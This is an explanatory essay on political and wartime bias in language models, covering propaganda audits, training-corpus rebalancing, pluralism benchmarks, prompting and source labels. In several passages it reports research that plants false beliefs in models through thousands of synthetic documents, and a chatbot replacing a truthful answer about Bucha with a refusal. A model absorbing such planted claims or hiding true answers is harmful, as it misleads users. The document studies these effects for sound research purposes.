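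DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian, but in Russian it used the Kremlin's terms in two of its seven answers (29%), such as calling the 2014 Maidan revolution a "coup". A model that had learned from Russian-language state media would do this, but so would a chatbot that retrieved Russian pages or adapted to its user. Samokhodskyi's explanation, that languages may form disconnected spaces inside a model, remains a hypothesis.

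Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in six out of seven (86%) of its Russian answers and refused six out of seven of the same questions in English. In one case, Samokhodskyi filmed Alice writing a truthful answer about Bucha and then replacing it with a refusal. The model could evidently produce the true account, so the most likely reason users didn't see it is a filter applied afterwards, rather than the training text.

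An answer can also be slanted by its wording, even if it contains no false claim. Shabat, Guy and Radinsky (2026), in *Propaganda Signals in LLMs*, wrote neutral English statements about events in the war and paired each with texts from Russian- and Ukrainian-oriented news outlets and Telegram channels. They had several models write about the events under different prompts, and measured whether the meaning of each output was closer to the Russian-oriented or the Ukrainian-oriented texts. They also checked how the outputs leaned in five categories: framing, emotional manipulation, the credibility of sources, appeals to group identity, and place names. For example, the spelling "Kiev" comes from the Russian name for Ukraine's capital, and "Kyiv" comes from the Ukrainian name.

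Each model had a leaning that persisted when the prompt changed, and the usual measures of factual accuracy didn't detect it. This persistence makes the wording of one prompt an unlikely cause. It suggests that the leaning comes from the model's training text or post-training, but the comparison can't separate those two.

However, an answer that leans toward one side can still be accurate. Where Russian-oriented texts deny an event that happened, an accurate answer should be closer to the Ukrainian-oriented texts. If a Ukrainian channel exaggerated Russian losses, the reverse would apply. A model that stayed halfway between the two sides on every event would often be wrong. The measure is most useful where both sides accept the same facts and differ only in how they describe them.

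### Tests with web search switched off

The Institute of the Estonian Language, which the Estonian government funds, tested models without search. Its leaderboard, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, has six benchmarks, one of them on propaganda, and the institute publishes the data. A model's overall score averages its results on whichever of the six it has taken, including tests of Estonian idioms and trivia, so its overall rank is a poor measure of how it handles propaganda.

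The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes the propaganda benchmark, in which the institute asked 60 models 75 questions in three languages. The questions covered 14 narratives in neutral, biased and manipulative wording. The model Claude Opus 4.5 scored each answer from 1 to 5, with 1 for repeating Russian talking points. The tested models had no search or other tools, so a low score must reflect what they had learned, including in post-training, or how they responded to the wording of the question.

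Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest, but a Claude model was also the judge and may have favoured them. Experts from Propastop, an Estonian group that tracks disinformation, validated the judge, and an earlier test of a Gemini judge found no favouritism towards its own answers. A second judge from another company would still make the top of the ranking easier to trust.

The bottom of the ranking is less open to that suspicion, unless the judge also penalised the style of particular rivals. All four models from the French company Mistral did badly. Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews that the institute considered them likely to use Russian propaganda in their answers, and Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the most advanced of them ranked 47th. The newspaper added that the study doesn't prove that Mistral spreads disinformation on purpose or is under foreign influence. Some Chinese models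 did better, so the developer's home country is a poor guide to how a model will rank.

For *What does AI think about Ukraine?*, the Ukrainian journalism site Texty.org.ua and its partner OpenBabylon ran a larger test of trained-in answers. They put 2,803 multiple-choice questions in English to 27 open models with no more than about 30 billion parameters. Each question had four options, labelled as pro-Ukrainian, Western neutrality, Russian propaganda, or ignorant. Models chose the Russian propaganda option most often on history (26.9%), geopolitics (24.4%) and national identity (22.8%). Chinese models chose it 19.7% of the time overall, more often than models from any other country.

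The labels reflect a Ukrainian standpoint, as the project largely acknowledges. It counts Western neutrality as a type of bias and says that the pro-Ukrainian option isn't always objective. Some options are testable claims. For instance, one Russian option was that Kazakhstan recognises Russia's "legitimate interests in the region", and the project says there is no evidence for this. Others are interpretations. In a question about national identity, the "Russian propaganda" option was that deep historical ties to Russia complicate the formation of a separate Ukrainian identity. A historian could accept part of that statement and still reject everything the Kremlin infers from it. If a Russian newsroom had written the options and labelled the pro-Ukrainian one "Ukrainian propaganda", the same chatbot answers would have produced very different results.

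The project attributes the Chinese models' answers to Chinese news, which often carries Russian material. But it didn't examine the models' training text, and one of its examples is a model that DeepSeek built by further training Meta's Llama. Models from the same company can also differ widely. Two small Microsoft models from the Phi-4-mini family ended up near opposite ends of the ranking. One chose the pro-Ukrainian option about 40% of the time, and the other, which Microsoft had trained further for reasoning, at most 18%. The national averages ranged only from 22.1 to 30.8%. Post-training, or trouble with the answer format, can evidently affect the results more than the country of origin does.

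### Rival complaints about Gaza

Training text about the war in Gaza has drawn strong opinions but much less measurement than training text about the war in Ukraine. In an opinion article for The Jewish Chronicle (2025), Aharon Cohen-Mohliver of London Business School argued that two years of distorted reporting, especially by the BBC, have become part of language models and will turn them against Israel for years. Cohen-Mohliver wrote that false or premature reports vastly outnumber the later corrections, and that foreign media reported extreme statements by Israeli ministers at length without explaining that these were not government policy.

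Many supporters of the Palestinians see the opposite bias in the same coverage, saying that Western media favour Israel by giving more weight to its officials and its dead. If they are right, a model that learned from those media would lean towards Israel. Both complaints combine an opinion about the coverage with an inference about how training on it affects a model.

The inference is reasonable, since pretraining favours a widely copied first report over a rare correction, whichever side the report harms. But Cohen-Mohliver gives no count of training text, and the evidence in the article is a conversation with one unnamed model. The model first answered that Western media had a consistent bias in favour of Israel, and its answer changed after the user had it score headlines against criteria the user supplied. A model's answers about the media don't measure its training text, and the change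 may show only how easily a persistent user can alter those answers.

The article's examples also mix questions about events, such as who struck a hospital, with the legal question of whether Israel has committed genocide. Cohen-Mohliver calls the accusation of genocide libellous, while others regard denying it as propaganda. A researcher who counted every article that mentions genocide as proof of skew, in either direction, would be assuming an answer to the legal question.

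Steinert and Kazenwadel's test of GPT-3.5 on Israeli airstrikes is the closest measurement, though it did not concern this war in particular. GPT-3.5 gave different death tolls in Hebrew and Arabic, so a claim that models favour one side could look true or false depending on the language of the question. For the current war, researchers could count first reports and corrections in an open corpus for incidents that harmed each side's reputation, then ask models about the same incidents in Hebrew, Arabic and English with web search switched off.

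## Adding other viewpoints as a remedy

If such a count found that one side's account of an incident barely appears in the corpus, the obvious remedy would be to add more of it. A later instruction to be fair cannot supply the names, dates and arguments that the training text left out.

This argument shows that the missing text is necessary but doesn't show that it is enough. Pretraining reproduces the frequencies of competing accounts, so a model may learn the added account and still give nearly everyone the more common one. The remedy's effect therefore depends on where in training the second account is added, how much of it there is, and whether the people it belongs to would recognise it as their own.

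### Changing the training text

Filtering out unwanted sources is the bluntest method, but it would miss most of the official Chinese wording in CulturaX, which appears mainly outside known government and news sites. A filter that caught everything would remove Russian coverage of the August 2008 war, and a model trained without any of that coverage couldn't explain why so few Russians blamed their own government for the war.

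Removing copies is fairer, because the same rule applies to both sides, and it can change the balance a great deal. Suppose 60 passages support account A and 40 support account B, but 50 of the 60 are reprints of one news agency report. If the developer keeps only one copy of that report, A has 11 passages left and its share falls from 60% to 22%. But this only works on copied wording, so a ministry keeps its advantage when journalists repeat its claims in their own words. Removing copies can also make a model worse, as FineWeb's developers found when they trained models on fully deduplicated text.

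A developer can instead use some sources more often than others. In the English part of FineWeb, each page from Ukrainian state media would have to appear about 52 times to match the Russian total. Slocum and colleagues found that, for plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents works about as well as using many different ones, but they did not test anything on this scale. Even if the two totals matched, private and Western media could still make one side's account more common.

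Adding text in other languages avoids the repetition, since Ukrainian outlets publish far more in Ukrainian than in English. But the benefit may be mostly limited to the model's answers in Ukrainian. When Waight and colleagues trained a model on scripted Chinese news, its English answers shifted less than its Chinese ones. Translating the added text into English would probably help more, but somebody has to choose what to translate.

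Developers say little about which of these methods they use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, lists deduplication and classification among the company's ways of cleaning training text but gives no detail about political sources. It also states that the company's web crawler follows website operators' instructions and doesn't open pages that require a login. Independent newspapers behind paywalls are therefore missing unless the company gets their text another way, such as by paying for it.

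### What "balanced" could mean

A developer who rebalances a corpus needs a target mix of viewpoints, and at least three targets are reasonable. Suppose the developer collects 1,000 documents about a war between a large country and a small one over a border region. Of these, 900 give the large country's account (A), 80 give the small country's (B) and 20 give a third account common among the region's inhabitants (C). Among historians who have studied the war, 20% support A, 60% support B and 20% support C. Of the 100,000 people who lived where the fighting took place, 10,000 hold A, 30,000 hold B and 60,000 hold C.

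| Target | A | B | C | Most documents usable without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (text as collected) | 90% | 8% | 2% | 1,000 |
| Equal documents | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 60 |
| Expert support | 20% | 60% | 20% | 100 |
| Affected population | 10% | 30% | 60% | 33 |

If a model always gives its most likely answer, it will give A when trained on the text as collected, B when the developer weights by expert support, and C when the developer weights by affected population. If each account had an equal number of documents, the answer would depend on the wording of the question. The choice of target therefore largely determines the answer, and each target involves another choice. For instance, if "affected" includes every citizen of both countries, the large country's account could easily receive the most weight again.

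As the last column shows, the scarcest account limits every mixture, so the developer must either throw away at least 90% of the documents or repeat the same 20 documents many times.

The right mix of viewpoints depends on the kind of claim. Expert support is the best guide for claims about what happened and, with more caution, about causes. When some people deny an established fact, weighting by expert support correctly gives a mix close to 100–0, whereas including equal numbers of documents from each side would create false balance. But historians have no special authority over whether a state's territorial integrity matters more than a minority's wish to leave, and on such questions the views of the affected population deserve more weight. One newspaper article can contain all these kinds of claim, and a developer who weights whole documents cannot weight them separately.

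Researchers face the same choice when they score answers. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, found six distinct viewpoints on gun laws among Americans. An answer that reflected only two of them, the view held by 61% of participants and a mixed position held by 5%, would score 0.33 if every viewpoint counted equally and about 0.66 if each were weighted by how many people hold it.

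### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have added the other side's documents to a one-sided corpus about a real war and measured what changed. In the closest experiment, by Pham and colleagues, models split their probability almost evenly between two conflicting biographies of invented people. That shows a model can learn both accounts, but unlike claims about a real war, a claim about which university an invented person attended has no supporters, no vocabulary of its own and no connection to anything else the model has read.

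Researchers could adapt the design that Waight and colleagues used for Chinese news. They would train copies of one model on, say, 40,000 Russian state media articles about the 2008 war, replacing 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% or 50% of them with Georgian articles on the same incidents. Other copies would get unrelated Georgian articles in the same proportions, to separate the effect of the Georgian account from the effect of the Georgian articles' style. The researchers would then repeat the experiment with the countries reversed.

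Tests of this remedy would need to measure at least two things: which account the model gives when a question names neither side, and how well it can describe the minority account on request, preferably as judged by people who hold it. The training loss suggests that the description would improve once the minority account made up a few per cent of the text on the dispute, but that the default answer would barely change until the two accounts were close to equal. If the default answer did shift at 5%, that would be good news for the remedy and evidence that models do more than match frequencies.

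### Asking for fairness in the prompt

Users can't change the training text, but they can ask for an unbiased answer. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps, using 109 events from 55 historical conflicts, such as the First Opium War, between the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. For each event, they wrote a neutral description and two opposing national viewpoints. A model then had to choose one viewpoint, call both incorrect or misleading, or call both equally correct. Because the prompt included both accounts, the test measured which one a model chose, not whether it could recall them.

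The researchers varied the prompt by adding a sentence that asked for an answer "unbiased and free from reliance on stereotypes", naming the country behind each viewpoint, or swapping the country names so that the Chinese viewpoint was labeled as American. The table gives results for the 14 events that involved the United States and China.

| Model | American viewpoint, original prompt | American viewpoint, fairness requested | American viewpoint, countries named | Both incorrect, original prompt | Both incorrect, countries swapped |
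|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.0% | 83.3% | 71.4% | 0% | 42.9% |
| GigaChat-Max | 71.4% | 66.7% | 14.3% | 0% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31.0% | 35.7% | 23.8% | 9.5% | 66.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.6% | 23.8% | 38.1% | 4.8% | 76.2% |

Asking the models to be fair had almost no effect. Each model gave 42 answers, three per event, and the first two columns of results never differ by more than two answers. Naming the countries had a larger but inconsistent effect. GigaChat, a Russian model, mostly switched to calling both viewpoints equally correct, while GPT-4o-mini became more likely to pick the American viewpoint on events involving Britain and the United States, going from 76% of the time to 91%.

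The swapped labels show that the models responded to a country's name as well as to the argument, since GPT-4o-mini did not keep choosing the same texts after the swap. This is less clear evidence of favouritism. A defence of Chinese policy labelled as American is misleading, so a model that rejected both viewpoints may have detected the mismatch. Salnikov and colleagues suggest that the models were confused.

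The study also treats a preference for one country's viewpoint as bias without establishing which viewpoint is more accurate. On some events, one viewpoint may fit the evidence better, and then "equally correct" is the wrong answer. Two viewpoints can also leave out the relevant people. The dataset presents the Korean War as a dispute between the Soviet Union and the United States, and the researchers acknowledge that it lacks Korean perspectives.

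A more forceful instruction did change the answers. When told to answer as a Chinese patriot, the models picked the Chinese viewpoint over the American one in 93 to 100% of cases. So a prompt can easily move a model to a particular side, but a general request for fairness doesn't specify what a fair answer would contain.

Other work is more encouraging about small changes to the prompt. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and that such a change led many models to take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. This doesn't contradict the finding about historical conflicts, because Hall's team measured how readers perceived the answers, and a reader who has never heard of the Georgian account won't notice that it is missing.

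A prompt can also narrow an answer. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' answers with the range of claims people made in real discussions, and reports that models covered fewer viewpoints after the user revealed a belief. Someone who begins with "As a Russian, I know we stopped a genocide" may therefore be the least likely to see the other side's case.

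Giving models documents instead of instructions has had mixed results. When Li and colleagues retrieved state media from every country that claimed a territory, the models' answers became more consistent across languages but agreed less with Wikipedia. Arguments in the prompt may also fail to correct a model that has thoroughly learned a false claim, as Slocum and colleagues found when they had a second model debate the models they had trained.

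### Training a model to present several views

In post-training, a developer can reward a model for including several views even when the user hasn't asked for them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues take their terms for this from a 2024 paper by Taylor Sorensen and others, which distinguishes three aims. A model has Overton pluralism if a single answer presents all the reasonable views on a question. (The Overton window is the range of opinions acceptable in public debate.) It has steerable pluralism if users can direct it to a particular view. It has distributional pluralism if, over many attempts, it gives each view about as often as people in some population hold it.

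Pretraining alone produces something like distributional pluralism, in which a model gives different accounts when asked the same question repeatedly. But the accounts appear in the same proportions as in the corpus, and a user who asks once sees only one. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that post-training produces longer answers that combine what the pretrained model would have spread over several answers. The remedy needs such answers for a war with two well-documented accounts, but combining a model's answers can't add an account that none of them contained.

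The remedy then depends on which views count as reasonable. In Sorensen's definition, an answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Under the second condition, denying a massacre would count as reasonable if a government had persuaded most of its citizens that it never happened. Poole-Dayan and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing only questions that facts can't settle, but chatbot users can also ask questions that facts do settle.

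To measure Overton pluralism, the researchers recruited 1,208 Americans. Each participant gave their views on three of 60 questions, voted on other people's statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight models represented their own view. The researchers grouped participants by their votes and counted a group's viewpoint as covered if the group rated an answer at least 4 on average. The models, from 2024 and 2025, covered 35% to 41% of viewpoints on average. Choosing the best of the eight answers for each viewpoint raised coverage to only 69%.

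They also compared seven of the models with an earlier study of how politically slanted the models seemed to people. The models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. Seven models are too few to establish this, but a link is plausible. An answer that spells out an unpopular view may look like an endorsement of it, while a vague, centrist answer offends nobody even though it represents few people.

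Coverage alone is easy to game, since a model could list every view it can think of. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs it with validity:

coverage = views both in the answer and in the reference set / views in the reference set

validity = views both in the answer and in the reference set / views in the answer

Suppose the people involved in a war recognise four accounts of it, and a model lists ten, including all four. Its coverage is 4/4, or 100%, but its validity is only 4/10, and a reader would have to guess which six those people don't recognise. The paper points out that the reference set, here the four recognised accounts, depends on who proposed the views and who judged them defensible, and suggests letting it differ between groups. For the 2008 Russia-Georgia war, a reference set drawn up in Moscow would differ from one drawn up in Tbilisi.

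### Developers' tests of even-handedness

Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of political bias in late 2025. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes training Claude towards written character traits, including answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Anthropic wants Claude to stay accurate on any topic, to represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and to be able to put each side's case in terms that side would accept. These aims fit the distinction between contested claims and denied facts quite well.

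The test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for help from opposite political positions, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A Claude model grades whether the two responses are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. By September 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and refused 2.1% of requests, while its predecessor scored 94.9% and refused 5.1%.

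With scores this high, the test can hardly separate the best models any more. The scores also depend on the grader. As graders, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92% of the pairs, but they disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

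OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, phrasing each topic in five ways, from charged liberal to charged conservative. A grader checks the answers for five faults. One of the three most common was asymmetric coverage, in which an answer emphasises one perspective or omits others even though several are legitimate and the user didn't ask for one side. On a bias scale from 0 to 1, the worst score among older models was 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI left out answers that relied on web search, so the results reflect what the models learned in training.

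OpenAI also estimates that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is low largely because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a thousand answered a politically slanted question, an overall rate of 0.01% could still mean that a tenth of those answers were biased.

Outside tests in 2026 gave mixed results. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reported that when *The Washington Post* put political questions to several models, the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly every answer, while Gemini presented both sides in over 90%. But Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a Swedish study of about 148,000 texts on 107 issues, in which GPT stood out for being mostly neutral and balanced.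 Grok was the exception, deviating from the middle ground on migration, crime and gender.

Researchers told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American races and not to list both sides. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% of answers and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers, so retrieval may explain part of its choices. Still, the result suggests that a model trained to present both sides can still have a strong preference, which appears when the user tells it to pick one.

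None of these tests includes questions about a war. Anthropic's deals mainly with American politics and OpenAI's with conversations in American English. In both settings, the opposing sides publish an enormous amount of text in the language of the question. A model could score perfectly on its treatment of Democrats and Republicans and still have learned almost nothing about South Ossetian accounts of the 2008 war.

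### When a model speaks for the other side

The main objection to adding viewpoints is that the added view may not be the one people actually hold. Some models can't or won't express certain views at all. *POW* (2025) mapped which political positions models would argue for and found that most would not or could not defend authoritarian or economically right-wing ones, though they readily argued for more extreme versions of their own left-liberal defaults. Further post-training could fix a refusal, but if a model can't express a view because of a gap in its training text, it needs more text. The range of positions models would argue for did widen from Llama 2 to Llama 4.

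Models asked to write from someone's viewpoint may exaggerate it. In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Lamia, Hossain and Khan (2025) asked GPT-4o to describe 197 events between 2000 and 2025, each from the viewpoints of a person directly affected and a person indirectly affected. For a mine collapse in Afghanistan, these were a survivor and a government official. The researchers then scored each text on a scale from the language GPT-4o used to describe events without playing anyone to the language it used when playing the person with no event to discuss. A high score means that the text reflects the role much more than the event, which the researchers call exaggeration.

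Directly affected people scored 0.458 on average and indirectly affected people 0.384. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed a similar gap. The texts about a North Korean missile test illustrate the problem. GPT-4o's North Korean officer spoke of "our sovereign right" and its UN diplomat of "a blatant disregard for global norms". Both phrases are believable but could have come from a press release.

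The researchers also used a small language model to estimate how likely the two accounts of an event were to contradict each other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average estimate was only 0.07, but the highest was 0.83. Among the ten highest estimates, those for military, political and moral subjects averaged 0.68 to 0.73 and those for non-ideological events averaged 0.50, though each average covers only a few events. Contradiction isn't necessarily a fault, since a victim's family and a campaigner against the death penalty ought to disagree about a governor who spares 167 prisoners.

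This evidence suggests caricature but doesn't prove it. The two people in each pair were not usually enemies, and nobody compared GPT-4o's survivors with real ones, who might speak just as emotionally. The scores came from automatic tools, and no human readers checked them. The researchers acknowledge that these tools can score a vivid style as exaggeration. The models are also old, but Underwood and colleagues found similar exaggeration when much newer models imitated writers of the past.

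Lamia and colleagues recommend including several perspectives on contested events and putting accurate details of what happened in the prompts. For a war, the safest source of the other side's account is what people on that side wrote, whether a developer adds it to the corpus or a search tool retrieves it. Generating the missing documents with a model would be cheap, as it was for Slocum and colleagues. But a model that had learned mostly from the opposing side would write that side's caricature of its enemy, and a model trained on those documents would learn the caricature as the enemy's own account.

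## Flagging contested claims as a remedy

A developer who can't get the other side's documents can still mark the available ones as one side's account. Developers can flag contested claims in two independent ways. They can label documents in the training corpus, in the hope that the model will rely less on some of them, or they can have the model tell users that a claim is disputed. A model may never mention a dispute even if its training text was labelled, and developers can use post-training or a prompt to have it attribute a claim to, for example, the Russian government without any labels in the corpus.

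### Teaching a model which label to rely on

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024, first posted in 2023) that a model can learn how much to rely on a label. They used a 2.8-billion-parameter model and facts about 4,000 famous people, and replaced most of the names with random strings such as "xyz".

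In the first stage, the model trained on questions and answers about these strings, for example that xyz was a queen. It also trained on separate statements linking each string to a name, such as "xyz Cleopatra". Every statement began with one of two random strings used as tags. One tag marked the statements for about 1,000 people, which always matched the answers, and the other marked the statements for another 1,000, which never did. The tags therefore had no meaning apart from whether the statements they marked matched the answers.

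In the second stage, the model trained only on statements about new strings, some with each tag. This stage included no questions and answers, so nothing in it showed which statements were right. The researchers then asked about the new people. The model answered more questions correctly when the statement had carried the reliable tag, although it had learned to predict the text of both kinds equally well. The effect was small but held up over 20 repetitions with different random strings.

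If real training works this way, a model could learn to discount a ministry's next death toll because its earlier ones conflicted with the rest of the corpus, even if nobody had labelled the ministry unreliable. But "reliable" again means only consistent with the other text, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could count as reliable by that standard.

A model can also absorb a source's mistakes because that source is usually right. When the researchers made the tags 95% accurate instead of 100%, the model relied more on false statements with the good tag than on true statements with the bad one. A model might likewise rely more on a respected newspaper's rare error about a war than on a correct report from an outlet that is usually wrong.

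The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. It appeared only when the person's name came last in the statement. In one test, a tag the model had never seen worked better than the reliable tag, which the researchers can't explain. They used only toy datasets and suggest trying real training text next.

### Warnings that made little difference

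Slocum and colleagues got a much less encouraging result when they varied how authoritative their synthetic documents seemed. They rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, to cite believable invented ones, or to remove all affiliations. None of these changes strongly affected whether the model accepted the false claim. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered acceptance on some tests, but this changed much more of the text, so it's hard to know why.

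The researchers also tested explicit warnings. One version of the documents opened with a notice that someone had inserted the text to make models believe something false, and another added a list of the false parts. The warnings reduced acceptance only of claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the false law of gravity, and had little or no effect on more plausible claims. Yet when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the warning and identified the text as false.

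One method that did work was to put the claim into training conversations, under an instruction that it was false but that the model must pretend to believe it. When the researchers later removed the instruction, the model no longer accepted the claim. The same approach was only partly effective with ordinary documents. The researchers think the instruction led the model to learn the claim as part of a role, separate from what it normally treats as true.

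These results suggest that the simplest training label, a line at the top of a ministry's articles stating that others dispute them, may not work. If labeling a plausible claim as false doesn't stop a model from absorbing it, labeling it as contested probably won't either.

The two studies are compatible because they tested labels under different conditions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues first gave their model about 2,000 examples showing how reliable each tag was. Slocum and colleagues relied on what their model had already learned about the institutions and warnings used as labels. They also trained it on 40,000 documents that all supported one claim, which could easily outweigh a small preference between sources. And they measured whether the model accepted the claim at all, while Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared how much their model learned from two kinds of statement.

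An experiment could combine the two designs. Researchers would train a model on many checkable claims from two invented news agencies, one usually right and the other usually wrong. They would then train it on thousands of articles from each agency about a new war, and apply the tests of belief depth. If the model still came to believe the unreliable agency's account, even a well-learned label would be a weak defence against a large number of articles.

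### Source addresses in training

A simpler label gives only the document's origin. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each web page's site address before its text for the first 90% of pretraining, then left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well on ten standard tests as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

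The address also gave users some control. The model got 60.9% of questions right on a test of common sense when the address of a trivia site came before the question, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Invented addresses could help too. Scrambling the addresses in training so that they contained no readable words showed that they mainly served to group documents from the same source. This fits the theory that models sort text by kind of author.

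Labels that grade a document have done less well. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference to the speed of pretraining, whereas full URLs did. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that training with labels can also make a model worse at identifying what kind of text it is reading when the passage is short.

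*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) came closer to the problem of competing accounts. The researchers trained models on news articles labelled with the address, country and continent of the source, then asked questions whose answers vary by country, such as which agency publishes census figures. Every model, including those trained without labels, was given the country with each question. At 3 billion parameters, the model trained with labels shifted towards the right answer for both countries in 24.1% of pairs, compared with 21.4% for one trained on the same text without labels.

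Who shelled Tskhinvali in 2008 doesn't depend on the country where the question is asked, unlike the name of the census agency. A model that had learned to match its answers to a country might give Russians the Russian account of the war and Georgians the Georgian one, which would widen the gaps between languages that audits have found. Source labels are more useful if the model learns to attribute claims to their source than if it learns to imitate the source.

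They would also miss text that has moved, such as the official Chinese wording on company and fiction sites in CulturaX.

Developers could instead mark the text itself. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes inserting a warning marker at random points in unsafe passages and later steering the model away from text it associates with that marker. The same technique might stop a model from writing like a state news agency, but it could also stop the model from explaining what the agency claimed.

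### Labels on documents in the prompt

Even in retrieval, where the model has both the document and the warning label in front of it, models often fail to discount a source when told to. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models one reliable source and one Reddit post, and instructed them to ignore the unreliable one when writing a summary. Across four models that are now old, including GPT-4o and o3, the Reddit post influenced between 57% and 87% of the summaries.

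In newer tests, models also misused information about a source's reliability. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave a Gemma and a Qwen model four-option questions, along with a source's predicted answer and how often that source was right. Both models shifted towards the source's answer even when its stated accuracy was 0%, which meant that the answer was wrong.

However, models differ widely in how they respond to a source's stated reliability. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a Gemma model adopted a source's wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the prompt described the source as 20% reliable, and 58.6% of the time when the prompt described it as 90% reliable. GPT-5.4 was much less sensitive to the stated figure. Following a source described as 90% reliable isn't necessarily a mistake, since the model couldn't know that the researchers had given the source a wrong answer.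 But a developer can't assume that the same warning about a state news agency will work on every model.

### What a flag in an answer can contain

An answer can flag a contested claim in three ways, which work best together. The first is to attribute the claim to whoever makes it, as in "Russia said that it intervened in Georgia to stop a genocide". The second is to note that others reject it. The third is to report what investigators found, in this case that the charge of genocide against Georgia was unfounded.

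Attribution and a notice of dispute can both be accurate and still mislead the reader. Someone who learns only that Russia alleged genocide and Georgia denied it may conclude that nobody knows who is right. Stating what the evidence supports prevents this, but it is the hardest part to write because it requires judging the sources instead of just listing them.

### Measuring how answers handle conflict

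Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, developed a way to measure whether an answer acknowledges conflicts among the documents behind it. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, then labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. Two scores follow:

count score = claims with both supporting and contradicting documents / all claims

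ratio score = average of contradicting / (supporting + contradicting) for each claim

Lower scores are better on both measures. In the researchers' example, four of an answer's six claims have documents both supporting and opposing them, so the count score is 0.67. A document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it. This rule favors qualified statements. For example, documents that recommend vaccination and documents that describe the exceptions can both count as support for "most people should get vaccinated, with some medical exceptions."

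The researchers checked the labelling step on 2,293 examples from existing datasets. Of these examples, 1,280 contained a conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash classified 93.5% of the examples correctly and caught 90.1% of the conflicts. The researchers then examined 50 of the cases where its labels disagreed with the datasets and blamed 28 on the datasets, some of whose answers were out of date.

Three models then wrote short reports on 100 controversial topics, using documents that disagreed. Asking the models to hedge and acknowledge conflicts barely helped. GPT-5.4 Mini's count score fell from 0.513 to 0.504, and more detailed instructions brought it only to 0.502. The detailed instructions worsened Qwen3-32B's score from 0.539 to 0.558.

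The measure may be partly responsible. Liu and colleagues suspect that detailed instructions led models to write "A reports X" and "B reports Y" as separate claims, each of which counts as taking a side. The score could therefore penalise careful attribution, even when a reader might find the report balanced.

Feedback about conflicts did improve accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The models chose between two answers using ten web pages. In one condition, the models were prompted to pay attention to the evidence. In another, they answered, received a list of the conflicts ConflictScore had found, and answered again.

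| Model | Web pages only | Told to weigh the evidence | Given the conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 86.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 80.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% |

Gemini first answered 50 of the questions with a detected conflict wrongly and 171 correctly. The feedback led it to correct 37 of the wrong answers and change five of the correct ones to wrong ones. So pointing out disagreement to a model doesn't have to make it change its answers indiscriminately, at least when one of the two options is right.

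In one of the researchers' published examples, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then switched to the wrong answer after being told that several of its web pages contradicted this. ConflictScore treats all documents as equally reliable, so a false claim can seem to seriously challenge a true one if enough pages repeat it.

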